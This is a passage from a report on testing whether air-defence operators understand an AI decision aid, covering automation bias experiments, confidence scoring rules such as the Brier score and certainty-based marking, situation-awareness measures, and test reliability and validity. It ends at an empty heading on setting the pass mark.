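Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task close to that of the air-defence operator. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, based on features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and with some features hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the instructions described this source as either thoroughly tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct.

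Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, because they know enough to feel confident but not enough to recognise its limits. They combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. They estimated that people at the bottom of the index changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people further up and 16% for people at the top.

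The pattern fits their theory, but changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. These percentages combine changes made after right and wrong advice, so the people at the top may have resisted bad advice, ignored good advice, or both. A separate analysis of people who had done poorly in practice is more informative. As their background in AI increased, the share of their changes that were correct rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

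Participants also found the task very hard. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5. Unlike a trained operator, someone who barely beats chance has good reason to listen to advice and cannot easily tell when it is wrong. The experiment measured general knowledge of AI, and participants learned nothing about how this aid identified aircraft, so it cannot show whether understanding the basis of an aid's recommendations helps people catch its errors.

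Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They analyzed errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could check the answer by looking at the aircraft.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
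| Practice answers that were correct | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (estimated) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change to follow correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were about half as likely to be misled by wrong advice, and the difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, background in AI, trust in AI, age and sex. The second and third rows describe the same behaviour, but the figures in the third are twice as high because they leave out rounds with correct advice, where nobody could make this error. Anyone reporting such a rate should therefore state its denominator.

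Kahn and colleagues call the behaviour in the last row algorithm aversion, meaning unwarranted rejection of an algorithm's advice. They acknowledge that people may have kept their answers because they were confident in them, not because they distrusted the AI. The number of rounds analysed is also close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests that the analysis includes rounds in which a person's first answer already matched the correct advice and needed no change. The 44% and 45% therefore probably overstate how often people rejected good advice, and the similarity between the groups is weak evidence that they were equally averse to it.

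The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as thoroughly tested, while this description made almost no difference to the public. This shows that the cadets paid attention to what they were told about testing. Kahn and colleagues see it as well-calibrated trust, but they randomised the accuracy of the advice under both descriptions, so the experiment could not show that the cadets followed the adviser more when it was more reliable.

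Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain why the cadets made fewer errors, but they did not test this. The cadets volunteered for a little course credit and answered three years after the public did, when AI tools were much more familiar. They also made their decisions in an online survey, without the noise, fatigue and consequences of real operations.

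### The Patriot shootdowns and what to train

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in separate accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They write that an error in an automated decision aid set off a cascade of human and machine failures, and that the established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made this easier.

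Crews need to train with false alarms. If the aid is right in every exercise, crews learn that approving its recommendations always works. They may never have to decide what evidence would justify refusing one, or practise finding that evidence in the time available.

Testers should also consider established practice when interpreting a failure. Kahn and colleagues note that procedures may instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the fault lies with the organisation rather than a biased operator. A scenario should therefore use the unit's real procedures and time limits. If nearly every operator approves the flag on the airliner without calling the civil controller, the tester should check whether the procedure leaves time for the call before sending them for retraining.

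In a second experiment, Skitka tested several ways to stop people from following wrong instructions, using the same flying task with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and another learned that they had to. A third also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Out of six wrong instructions, the groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59. Only the third group did significantly better than the others. Neither adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen nor having a second crew member made a significant difference. None of these measures reduced omission errors.

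Teaching people about automation bias therefore seems more useful than ordering them to check, though the third group still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. Skitka doesn't report how often each group rejected correct instructions in this experiment, so the training may have made people better at spotting wrong instructions or just more likely to reject any instruction.

Distrusting a correct aid can also be dangerous in air defence. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this identification under extreme stress. Training crews only to catch the aid's errors could encourage the same mistake. Exercises should therefore also include an aircraft that looks threatening to the crew but is correctly left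 unflagged by the aid, and observers should record whether the crew checks the evidence before overruling the aid.

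## Scoring confidence so that confident mistakes cost most

Suppose two operators wrongly say that the air-defence aid will flag Track B, the fast, descending aircraft whose transponder replies. One is guessing and would check before acting, but the other is certain and would not. A tester who only marks both answers wrong cannot tell which operator is more dangerous.

The tester can ask users to rate their confidence in each answer. But if the ratings affect the score, users will give whichever ratings they expect to score highest, so the tester needs a scoring rule that gives honest ratings the highest expected score.

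### Why simple marking encourages overclaiming

If a right answer earns one mark and a wrong answer earns none, guessing can't lower a score. Someone who is 51% sure of "yes" and someone who is 99% sure should both answer "yes", so the tester can't tell them apart. Shuford and Brown (1974), in *Rationale of Computer-Administered Admissible Probability Measurement*, therefore call a choice of answer a coarse measure of knowledge.

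If a yes-or-no question gives one mark for a right answer and takes one off for a wrong answer, someone who is 60% sure still gains an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 marks by answering. They will therefore answer just as someone who is certain does, and their answer won't show that they were less sure.

A tester could instead ask for a probability and use it directly as the mark. Let p be how sure a person really is that their answer is right, and q how sure they say they are. The mark is q if the answer is right and 1 − q if it is wrong, so the person can expect

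pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q.

Under this linear score, the expected mark rises with q whenever p is above 0.5, so the best policy is always to claim 100%, which encourages people to exaggerate. Someone who is 60% sure can expect 0.52 marks for saying so and 0.60 for claiming to be certain.

### The Brier score

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, squares the error in a user's stated confidence, so the most confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. If q is the user's stated probability of being right, the penalty is (1 − q)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one. A lower score is better.

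| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

Raising a stated confidence from 80% to 95% lowers the penalty by 0.0375 if the answer is right and raises it by 0.2625 if the answer is wrong. The possible loss is seven times the possible gain, so the higher confidence makes sense only for someone very likely to be right.

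The expected penalty shows that honesty is the best policy at every level of confidence:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

If someone is really p sure of an answer and states a confidence of q, their expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Their choice of q affects only the first term, which is smallest when q equals p. Someone who is 60% sure can expect a penalty of 0.24 for saying so and 0.40 for claiming certainty. A scoring rule is called proper if people minimize their expected penalty by stating their real confidence.

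Suppose two candidates each answer ten questions about the aid. The bold candidate is 95% sure of every answer and gets seven right, while the cautious candidate is 60% sure of each and gets six right.

- Bold candidate: (7 × 0.0025 + 3 × 0.9025) ÷ 10 = 0.2725
- Cautious candidate: (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) ÷ 10 = 0.24

The bold candidate gets more answers right but has the worse Brier score, because three confident mistakes account for nearly all of the penalty. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would score 0.25, which is also better than the bold candidate's.

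The logarithmic score is another proper rule. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the person gave to the right answer, so someone who is 100% confident in a wrong answer receives an infinite penalty. That is probably too harsh for a test in which people sometimes press the wrong key.

### Splitting the score into three parts

A Brier score does not show whether someone did badly because they knew little or because they misjudged what they knew. To find out, the tester groups the answers by stated confidence and splits the score:

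Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the confidence stated in each group and the share of its answers that were right. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and the person's overall share of right answers, so it is high when someone's confident answers are right much more often than their doubtful ones. Both averages weight each group by its share of the answers. Uncertainty is the overall share of right answers multiplied by the share of wrong ones.

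The table also includes a discerning candidate, who is 90% sure of five answers and gets all five right, and is 50% sure of the other five and gets two right.

| Candidate | Right answers | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 7 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.2725 |
| Cautious | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Discerning | 7 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

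The bold and discerning candidates got the same number of answers right, but the discerning candidate's score is less than half as high, mainly because that candidate knew which answers to doubt. The other two have no resolution because they gave every answer the same rating.

In weather forecasting, uncertainty depends only on the weather, so it is the same for everyone who forecasts the same days. Here it depends on how many answers each person got right, so a tester should not treat it as a measure of how hard the questions were.

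Ten questions are enough to detect extreme overconfidence. If each of the bold candidate's answers had a 95% chance of being right, three or more mistakes would occur in only about 1% of tests. But ten questions are too few to rank people reliably. With one more right answer, the bold candidate would have scored 0.1825 and easily beaten the cautious one. *Probabilistic Forecasts and Reproducing Scoring Systems* (Brown, 1970) warns that it may take many forecasts to distinguish accurate forecasters from inaccurate ones.

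The choice of questions matters even more than their number, because confidence scoring can penalise a wrong mental model only if the test includes questions that expose it. Suppose an operator wrongly thinks the aid flags fast, descending aircraft, and so predicts nine of its sixteen input patterns correctly. If that operator is 95% sure every time, a test of all sixteen patterns gives a Brier score of about 0.40, much worse than answering 50% throughout. A test of only the nine patterns the operator predicts correctly gives 0.0025, which is almost perfect.

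### Certainty-based marking

Many people find it hard to say whether they are 70% or 75% sure. Certainty-based marking, which Tony Gardner-Medwin developed at University College London (UCL), asks them to choose from three levels instead. Moodle's *Using certainty-based marking*, part of the documentation for an online learning platform, gives these marks:

| Certainty level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Expected mark |
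|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | 1 | 0 | p |
| 2 (middle) | 2 | −2 | 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 |
| 3 (high) | 3 | −6 | 3p − 6(1 − p) = 9p − 6 |

Level 2 is better than level 1 when 4p − 2 is greater than p, which means p is above two-thirds, or about 67%. Level 3 is better than level 2 when 9p − 6 is greater than 4p − 2, which means p is above 80%. People therefore do best by choosing level 1 below 67%, level 2 between 67% and 80%, and level 3 above 80%.

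Under this scheme, the bold candidate would choose level 3 throughout and get 21 − 18 = 3 marks out of a possible 30. The cautious candidate would choose level 1 and get 6. The discerning candidate would get 15 marks for the five confident answers and 2 for the rest, for a total of 17. Gardner-Medwin's *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science* likewise describes the students who do well as those who can tell when they are sure and when they are partly guessing.

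The levels have numbers because, according to Moodle, words like "sure" and "very sure" mean different things to different people. The marks and penalties give each level the same meaning for everyone who wants the highest expected mark.

The scheme also works on a large scale. Gardner-Medwin (2006), in *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking*, reports that UCL had used it in 17 medical exams, each with 250 to 300 true-or-false questions and more than 300 students. However, students may think they did worse than they did. Gardner-Medwin points out in *Optimisation of certainty-based assessment scores* that the percentage of available marks students get is typically lower than the percentage of questions they answer correctly. The cautious candidate got 60% of the answers right but only 20% of the possible marks, which looks very poor to anyone used to ordinary exams. A tester should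 explain this before the test and report the number of right answers alongside the mark.

### Confidence testing in the US military

Testing people this way is much older than explainable AI. In the early 1960s, researchers in several countries independently devised scoring systems under which people did best by stating the probabilities they actually believed. Shuford, Albert and Massengill brought this work together in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (1966). They called a procedure admissible if students, whatever their level of knowledge, could maximise their expected score only by honestly stating their degrees of belief. The US Air Force, which wanted better information processing in command and control, partly sponsored the research.

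Emir Shuford later worked with Thomas Brown at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, on computer programs that gave such tests. They wrote their 1974 report for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which wanted better methods for selecting and training military personnel. Students answered by choosing a point on a line for questions with two possible answers, or in a triangle for questions with three. A point closer to a corner of the triangle meant more confidence in that corner's answer. Shuford and Brown hoped that students would learn to express uncertainty in numbers and that teachers would find out more about what students knew.

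RAND also wanted intelligence analysts to express uncertainty in numbers. Brown and Shuford (1973), in *Quantifying Uncertainty into Numerical Probabilities for the Reporting of Intelligence*, argued that numerical probabilities are more precise than words and can be scored afterwards, but that people would need training and motivation to use them. That June, Andrew Marshall, a critic of how US intelligence agencies expressed uncertainty, sent their leaders a RAND paper on ways to express it. According to *ICs Struggle to Express*, the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with numerical probabilities in 1976.

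The practice did not become universal. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, searched unclassified US intelligence estimates and found that they often used words such as "could". Nobody can score a forecast that something "could" happen, because it will be right whatever happens. An operator's answer that the aid "could" flag Track B can't be scored for the same reason.

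### Separating knowledge from readiness to say "true"

Researchers at the defence company BAE Systems developed Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA) to measure what commanders know about a battle. People read a statement, such as "A column of enemy tanks is now leaving the city", mark it true or false, and rate their confidence in the answer. Its successor, QASA, uses the same kind of questions but usually different formulas.

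Either version gives three results: what people know, how much they think they know, and how readily they accept information as true. A tester could adapt the technique to the air-defence aid with statements such as these:

- "A silent transponder adds more points than speed does." (True)
- "The aid can flag an aircraft whose transponder replies." (False)

Suppose an operator accepts 90% of the true statements and 60% of the false ones. If half the statements are true, the operator gets (90 + 40) ÷ 2 = 65% right. A second operator accepts 70% of the true statements and 30% of the false ones, and gets 70% right. By signal detection analysis, applied here to statements instead of flags, the two operators are about equally good at telling true statements from false ones, despite their different scores.

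The analysis starts from the hit rate H, the share of true statements a person accepts, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of false statements they accept. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the standard formulas:

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, and most spreadsheets can calculate it. For the first operator, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.6) is 0.25, so d′ is about 1.03 and c is about −0.77. A d′ of 0 would mean the operator could not tell true statements from false ones, and a negative c means the operator tends to answer "true". For the second operator, d′ is 1.05 and c is 0. The two operators know almost the same amount, and the first has a lower percentage only because they accept statements more readily.

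QASA usually replaces these measures with A′ and B″, which Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA)*, prefer for small numbers of statements. When H is greater than F, the formulas are

A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) ÷ [4H(1 − F)]

B″ = [H(1 − H) − F(1 − F)] ÷ [H(1 − H) + F(1 − F)].

For the first operator, A′ = 0.5 + 0.39 ÷ 1.44, or about 0.77, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect score. B″ is (0.09 − 0.24) ÷ 0.33, or about −0.45, which again indicates a tendency to accept statements. An A′ below 0.5 means the person tends to believe false statements and reject true ones.

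Edgar and colleagues regard 20 statements as the absolute minimum, because with fewer, a few answers can influence the results too much. Even with ten true and ten false statements, d′ would rise from 1.03 to 1.28 if the first operator rejected one more false statement. The formula for d′ also fails when someone accepts all or none of the statements of one type. A common correction, which Wixted describes, replaces a rate of 1 with 1 − 0.5/N and a rate of 0 with 0.5/N, where N is the number of statements of that type. With ten true statements, a perfect hit rate becomes 0.95.

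An operator who is biased towards accepting statements in a written test will not necessarily approve too many flags. McGuinness (2004), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)*, leaves open whether the bias is a lasting trait, a reaction to recent events, or a product of this kind of question. Recent events may well play a part. In 1987, the crew of the USS Stark failed to treat an Iraqi aircraft as hostile, and its missiles killed 37 sailors. McClelland thinks this probably made ships' commanders in the Persian Gulf more willing to risk a false alarm. The following year, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner there. If McClelland is right, a tester who measures an operator's bias once cannot assume it will stay the same.

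### What studies of QUASA and QASA found

*QUASA* (Edgar, Smith and colleagues, 2000) describes the first trials, which took place in a wargame on a scale model of part of Germany. Four commanders played in each of three runs. They answered true-or-false questions disguised as requests from headquarters to confirm information, and none of them seemed to find this odd. In the first run, a commander with a very low knowledge score reported "Over ford. All clear" and almost immediately began taking heavy losses. In the third, a commander with a strong tendency to accept statements as true seemed to see enemies everywhere. Twelve performances are too few to establish how well the scores predict success.

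McGuinness reports a much larger trial, a two-week exercise in February 2003 in which teams from five nations planned together online. Every two hours, players judged five statements about an invented crisis. By the end, 45 players had each judged at least 100 statements.

Team A accepted 81% of the true statements, while the other teams averaged 68%, but it also accepted 45% of the false ones, the highest rate of any team. Its higher score on true statements came from a greater readiness to answer "true" rather than greater knowledge, since all five teams were similarly good at telling true statements from false ones and got about 71% of their answers right.

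Team A was also the least confident in its answers, so it is risky to infer confidence from how readily people accept information. The wargame's researchers did this loosely when they treated a strong tendency to accept statements as a sign of high confidence. Asking people to rate their confidence in each answer avoids the problem.

McGuinness compared confidence with accuracy by subtracting the share of right answers from average confidence, so a positive result means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. All five teams were underconfident, from −0.07 for the best calibrated to −0.26 for Team A. These figures are less certain than they look because players rated their confidence in words, from "very low" to "very high", and the researchers converted the words to numbers. A team that uses "high" sparingly will seem underconfident even if its members judge their own knowledge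 well, and teams from different countries may well use these words differently.

In an earlier study that McGuinness cites, drivers chose between two answers to questions such as "What is your current speed?" and rated their confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Older drivers were slightly less accurate than younger ones but were clearly overconfident.

In the 2003 exercise, people who knew nothing about the scenario judged how likely each statement was to be true from its wording alone, because a false statement made by adding "not" to a true one is often easy to spot. The researchers rewrote any statements whose wording suggested the answer. A German analyst then checked that non-native English speakers would understand the statements, and an intelligence specialist checked that they mattered to the operation.

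Edgar and colleagues report a similar process for a simulated factory fire. A senior fire officer wrote 42 statements, and the researchers tried them on 35 firefighters and kept 31. About 90% of the firefighters misjudged one of the dropped statements, "There was only a small amount of storage", probably because they disagreed with the officer about what "small" meant. The internal consistency of the statements was −0.01, far below the usual standard of 0.7. Firefighters who knew one fact were no more likely to know another, so an individual's total on this set would be a poor predictor of their total on a different set. Edgar and colleagues reply that it is debatable whether knowing one such fact should make a firefighter more likely to know another. That is fair for scattered facts at a fire, but a tester who wants to certify an operator needs evidence that the score is repeatable.

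Edgar and colleagues also ran two laboratory experiments on how confidence responds when a rule changes without warning. In the first, 64 people judged whether each of 104 abstract patterns belonged to a target category, such as red patterns with three lines. They rated their confidence and then learned whether they were right. After 52 patterns, the researchers changed the category. Among the 45 people who had learned the original rule, knowledge fell sharply, and confidence fell a little later.

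In the second experiment, people looked at street photographs and judged whether the person shown was a potential terrorist threat. The correct answer depended only on whether that person was carrying a bag, and this rule reversed halfway through. This time, confidence stayed fairly constant while knowledge fell, and the two were not significantly correlated. Edgar and colleagues suspect that people relied on their existing ideas of what a terrorist looks like and paid less attention to the feedback.

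The second result is more worrying for recommendation aids. If a software update changed the air-defence aid's weights, experienced operators might stay confident but no longer understand the aid, especially if the old rule matched what they already believed about hostile aircraft. Testers should therefore repeat the test after an update. The experiments are only suggestive, though, because participants judged pictures rather than an AI's behaviour, and the researchers excluded 19 of the 64 people in the first experiment and 17 of the 42 in the second for not having learned the original rule.

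### Where confidence scores mislead

A person can be well calibrated while knowing nothing about the subject. Someone who answers 20 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin and gives 50% confidence each time will be close to perfectly calibrated, but their answers tell the tester nothing about what they know. The cautious candidate, whose calibration was perfect, beat the coin-tosser's score by only 0.01. A tester who reports calibration should always report resolution and the number of right answers with it.

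An average can also hide one dangerous belief. If an operator is 99% sure of each of 20 answers and gets 19 right, the Brier score is an excellent 0.049, even though the one mistake could be the belief that the aid never flags an airliner. A tester should therefore look at each confident mistake individually.

A pass mark can bring back the incentive to gamble. Suppose a candidate is 60% sure of each of ten answers and needs 12 marks to pass under certainty-based marking. A candidate who honestly chooses level 1 every time can earn at most 10 marks and so cannot pass. If the candidate claims level 3 every time, eight right answers will earn 24 − 12 = 12 marks, and the chance of getting at least eight right is about 17%. Claiming level 3 lowers the expected total from 6 marks to −6, but a candidate who only wants to pass still has a reason to prefer it to level 1.

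A low pass mark has the opposite effect. Someone who is 90% sure of each of ten answers and needs only 6 marks has a 99.8% chance of passing by choosing level 1 throughout, but only a 93% chance by choosing level 3, which matches their confidence. Shuford and Brown warn that a proper scoring rule works only if students try to maximise their expected score, not their chance of exceeding a standard or beating their classmates. A single prize for the best score also encourages students to misreport their confidence, because overstating it may give them the best chance of coming first.

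Even without a pass mark, people's attitudes to risk can affect the confidence level they choose. Someone who is 85% sure can expect 1.65 marks at level 3 and 1.40 at level 2. But a wrong answer loses 6 marks at level 3 and only 2 at level 2, so a cautious person may reasonably choose level 2, and the tester would mistake that caution for doubt. People may also have reasons outside the test to misstate their confidence. Brown mentions conflicts of interest among forecasters, and an operator whose commander will see the results may want to look decisive.

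Others have never had to express a belief as a number. They may say 50% when they mean "I don't know", even if they lean strongly towards one answer, or say 100% when they mean "fairly sure". Finer scales do not necessarily help. McGuinness cites research in which people expressed their confidence better with two levels than on a continuous scale from 0% to 100%.

### Practice and separate minimums

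Practice with feedback can help with unfamiliarity. McClelland describes Dutch weather forecasters who gave probability forecasts for a year and then learned that their probabilities had been too high. By the end of the second year, their accuracy had improved markedly. There was no comparison group, so the extra experience may explain some of the improvement. A tester could give operators practice rounds, show them their marks after every answer, and point out how often they were right when they said they were 90% confident. The practice should cover an unrelated subject so that it doesn't teach them the answers to the real test.

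The pass mark is harder to deal with, because any threshold gives some people a reason to misstate their confidence. One remedy is to use the combined score only for feedback and to set separate standards for knowledge and confident errors. For example, a tester could require at least seven right answers out of ten and no more than one wrong answer given with at least 90% confidence.

| Candidate | Right answers (at least 7) | Confident errors (at most 1) | Result |
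|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 7 | 3 | fails |
| Cautious | 6 | 0 | fails |
| Discerning | 7 | 0 | passes |

The bold candidate cannot make up for confident mistakes with right answers elsewhere, and the cautious candidate cannot pass just by reporting low confidence. The results also indicate that the bold candidate has to unlearn a wrong idea, while the cautious candidate mainly needs to learn more about the aid. The tester should therefore find out which wrong idea led to the bold candidate's three mistakes.

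Candidates could still stay within the limit on confident errors by stating 50% confidence every time. The tester can make this harder by choosing a few facts that every operator has to know, such as that the aid never flags an aircraft whose transponder replies, and requiring a right answer with at least 80% confidence on each. An operator who states 50% then fails the question even if the answer is right, while claiming 90% without knowing the fact risks a confident error.

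## Checking that the test works and setting a pass mark

If a unit lets operators use the air-defence aid because they passed a test, it needs evidence that the test measures their understanding of the aid. Researchers have not agreed on a standard test, so the unit can't rely on evidence from one. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, report on a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, where XAI researchers tried to design experiments that others could reuse. One participant had reviewed 160 publications and found nearly 250 properties proposed for evaluating XAI systems, with many overlapping terms. Other participants complained that many XAI studies never involve people, and that researchers rarely repeat each other's experiments.

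The same participant suggested that researchers should say whether they are measuring understanding of the explanation, the output or the model. For the air-defence aid, these would be being able to read the explanation panel, knowing what "treat as hostile" means, and knowing the scoring rule. If researchers mix all three in one test without saying so, someone who has mastered only the panel could pass.

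The seminar's examples give understanding very different weight. When someone audits an AI system, Stumpf and colleagues count actual understanding among the most important things to measure. In their example of nurses who use an AI ranking to decide which patient gets an intensive-care bed, the test of understanding is optional, and the main measures are correct decisions and appropriate reliance. This may suit a comparison of two explanation displays, but a hospital that wanted to qualify individual nurses would still need to test their understanding, because a nurse who blindly follows good advice also makes mostly correct decisions.

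A unit that writes its own test has to establish that the test is reliable and valid. A test is reliable if the same person gets about the same score each time, and valid if the score reflects what the tester wants to measure. *Measures of Situation Awareness* (Fracker, 1991), a review for the US Air Force, illustrates the difference with the length of pilots' noses, which a tester could measure very consistently without learning anything about the pilots' skill in combat.

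### Covering the aid's real uses and failures

A test has content validity if its questions represent the knowledge that the job requires. To check this, the tester lists the decisions operators make with the aid and the ways the aid can mislead them, then confirms that the test has enough questions on each. The air-defence aid can mislead operators, for example, when a receiver wrongly reports silence, when an airliner has lost power, when an airliner is avoiding a storm, or when a hostile aircraft's transponder replies.

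As with prediction questions, a random sample of everyday tracks would include too few of these cases. Fracker says that irrelevant questions, such as how a transponder encodes its reply, also reduce content validity. He warns that a measure designed for one kind of mission may suit another poorly, so a unit that defends an airfield should review a test written for a warship before using it.

### Getting the same score twice

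Fracker treats each score as the sum of a true score and a random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of errors).

A tester can estimate a test's reliability by giving the same people the test twice, or two versions of it, and correlating the scores. Fracker did this with freeze probes, having 32 non-pilots monitor a simulated air battle on consecutive days. At each freeze, they had to recall where an aircraft had been or whether it was friendly, hostile or neutral. Scores on the two days correlated at only 0.13 for location and 0.49 for identity. Fracker suspects the correlations were low because people improved by different amounts with practice.

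The average scores for each experimental condition were much more consistent across his two experiments, so a freeze probe may be reliable enough for comparing two displays but too unreliable for deciding whether a particular operator is qualified.

Asking more questions helps. If a test has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts that a test k times as long will have reliability

kr ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r].

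The Spearman-Brown formula predicts that doubling the number of identity probes would raise their reliability from 0.49 to about 0.66, and that quadrupling it would raise reliability to about 0.79. The formula assumes that the new questions resemble the old ones, which they often don't. Verí describes a 12-question test of AI literacy with a reliability of 0.71. The formula predicts 0.91 for a 51-question version, but the actual 51-question version reached only 0.83.

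Scores for individual topics are even less reliable, because each depends on fewer questions. The 12-question test covers six topics, and Verí considers only its total score defensible. Fracker also warns against comparing a person's scores on two related topics, because subtracting one from the other removes much of what they have in common and leaves mostly error. But Stumpf and colleagues recommend analysing individual questions, because a total can hide which ones people find hard. A unit can do both if it uses the total for the pass mark and asks more questions about any topic where someone gives a wrong answer.

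### Teaching some people a false rule

A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. On a test of understanding, people who know how the aid works should do well, and people who are sure of a wrong account of how it works should not. A training unit can check this directly by teaching some people a wrong account.

The unit could recruit 60 cadets who will not be using the aid and randomly split them into two groups. One group learns the true rule (3 points for silence, 1 for each other sign, and a flag at 4). The other learns that the aid flags aircraft that are fast and descending. Both groups get the same amount of teaching and study the same practice tracks. These tracks all come from the nine input patterns on which the two rules agree, so nothing the second group sees will contradict what it has learned. Before the test, each cadet writes down the rule so the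 unit can check whether the teaching worked.

Everyone then takes the same 20-question test, and the graders do not know who learned which rule. On ten questions the two rules give the same answer, and on the other ten they give opposite answers. If cadets apply the rule they learned and slip on one question in ten, their average scores should look like this:

| | Rules agree (10 questions) | Rules disagree (10 questions) | Total |
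|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the true rule | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Taught the false rule | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Guessing | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The total score distinguishes the first group from the second, but not the second from people who are guessing. Scores on the questions where the rules give different answers make both distinctions. Confidence ratings should also differ, since the cadets with the false rule have good reason to feel sure.

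The test fails the check if many cadets with the false rule pass. This could easily happen with a different choice of questions. If the false rule and the correct one gave different answers to only four of the 20 questions, a cadet who applied the false rule without error would score 16, or 80%.

Thirty people per group is enough to reveal a bad test, but too few to prove that a test works. Even if none of the 30 cadets with the false rule passed, the pass rate among such people could be as high as about 10%. The unit should also repeat the experiment with other false rules, such as the belief that the aid flags anything silent.

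Afterwards, the unit has to teach the second group the true rule and confirm that they have given up the false one. That may take some effort because people defend their mental models against contrary evidence, which is why the unit should recruit cadets who are not about to operate the aid. A false belief from an hour's lesson may be weaker than one an operator has built up over months, so the unit should also collect wrong explanations from working operators and check that the test detects them.

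### Predicting who will catch errors

Criterion validity is the correlation between test scores and a result that matters. For the aid, that result is whether operators later reject wrong recommendations and accept correct ones. The unit could give the test and, some weeks later, run simulator scenarios in which some of the aid's recommendations are deliberately wrong. Observers who have not seen the test scores would record which recommendations each operator accepts.

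Everyone should take part in the scenarios, including those who did badly on the test. If only people who passed continue, their test scores will all be high, and this narrow range lowers the correlation between test scores and scenario performance even when the test is good. But Fracker warns that inexperienced people may understand the situation and still fail because they decide badly or handle the controls poorly. Observers can partly avoid this problem by recording whether an operator looked for the relevant evidence, as well as the final decision.

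In Fracker's experiment, the share of engagements in which people destroyed the enemy barely correlated with their scores for location (0.02) or identity (0.10). The unreliability of the probes, which Fracker suggests as a possible explanation, can't account for all of this, because measures with reliabilities of 0.49 (identity) and 0.48 (kills) could still correlate at up to 0.48. But with 32 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

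Verí proposes comparing test scores with samples of people's work 30 and 60 days later. Work samples are more realistic than a simulator, but the comparison works only if the AI makes enough mistakes in that time for people to catch. The unit should also check whether the test predicts performance better than information it already has, such as months of experience.

### How many questions a test needs

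Suppose the pass mark is 16 out of 20. For a candidate who scores exactly 16, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate, the share they would get right over a very large number of similar questions, is about 58% to 92%. The table compares longer tests with the same 80% pass mark.

| Pass mark | 95% interval for someone who just passes | Chance of passing with a true rate of 70% | Chance of passing with a true rate of 90% |
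|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 58–92% | 24% | 96% |
| 32 of 40 | 65–90% | 11% | 98% |
| 80 of 100 | 71–87% | 2% | 99.9% |

Twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to exclude people who guess, since someone who flips a coin for each answer will get 16 or more right only about 0.6% of the time. But they are too few to reliably exclude people somewhat below the standard, especially if retakes are allowed. A candidate who on average answers 70% of such questions correctly has about a 56% chance of passing at least once in three tries with fresh questions.

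No test is long enough to reliably classify candidates whose true rate is very close to the pass mark. Someone whose true rate is exactly 80% passes the 20-question test 63% of the time and the 100-question test 56% of the time. A unit can save effort by giving a second set of 20 questions only to candidates who score near the pass mark, and then using their combined score.

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Five questions about the same track are not, because an operator who misreads the track may get all five wrong. Simulator scenarios also take far longer than written questions, so running 100 of them is impractical. A sensible test combines many short predictions with a few scenarios and sets a separate minimum score for each type.

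### Setting the pass mark

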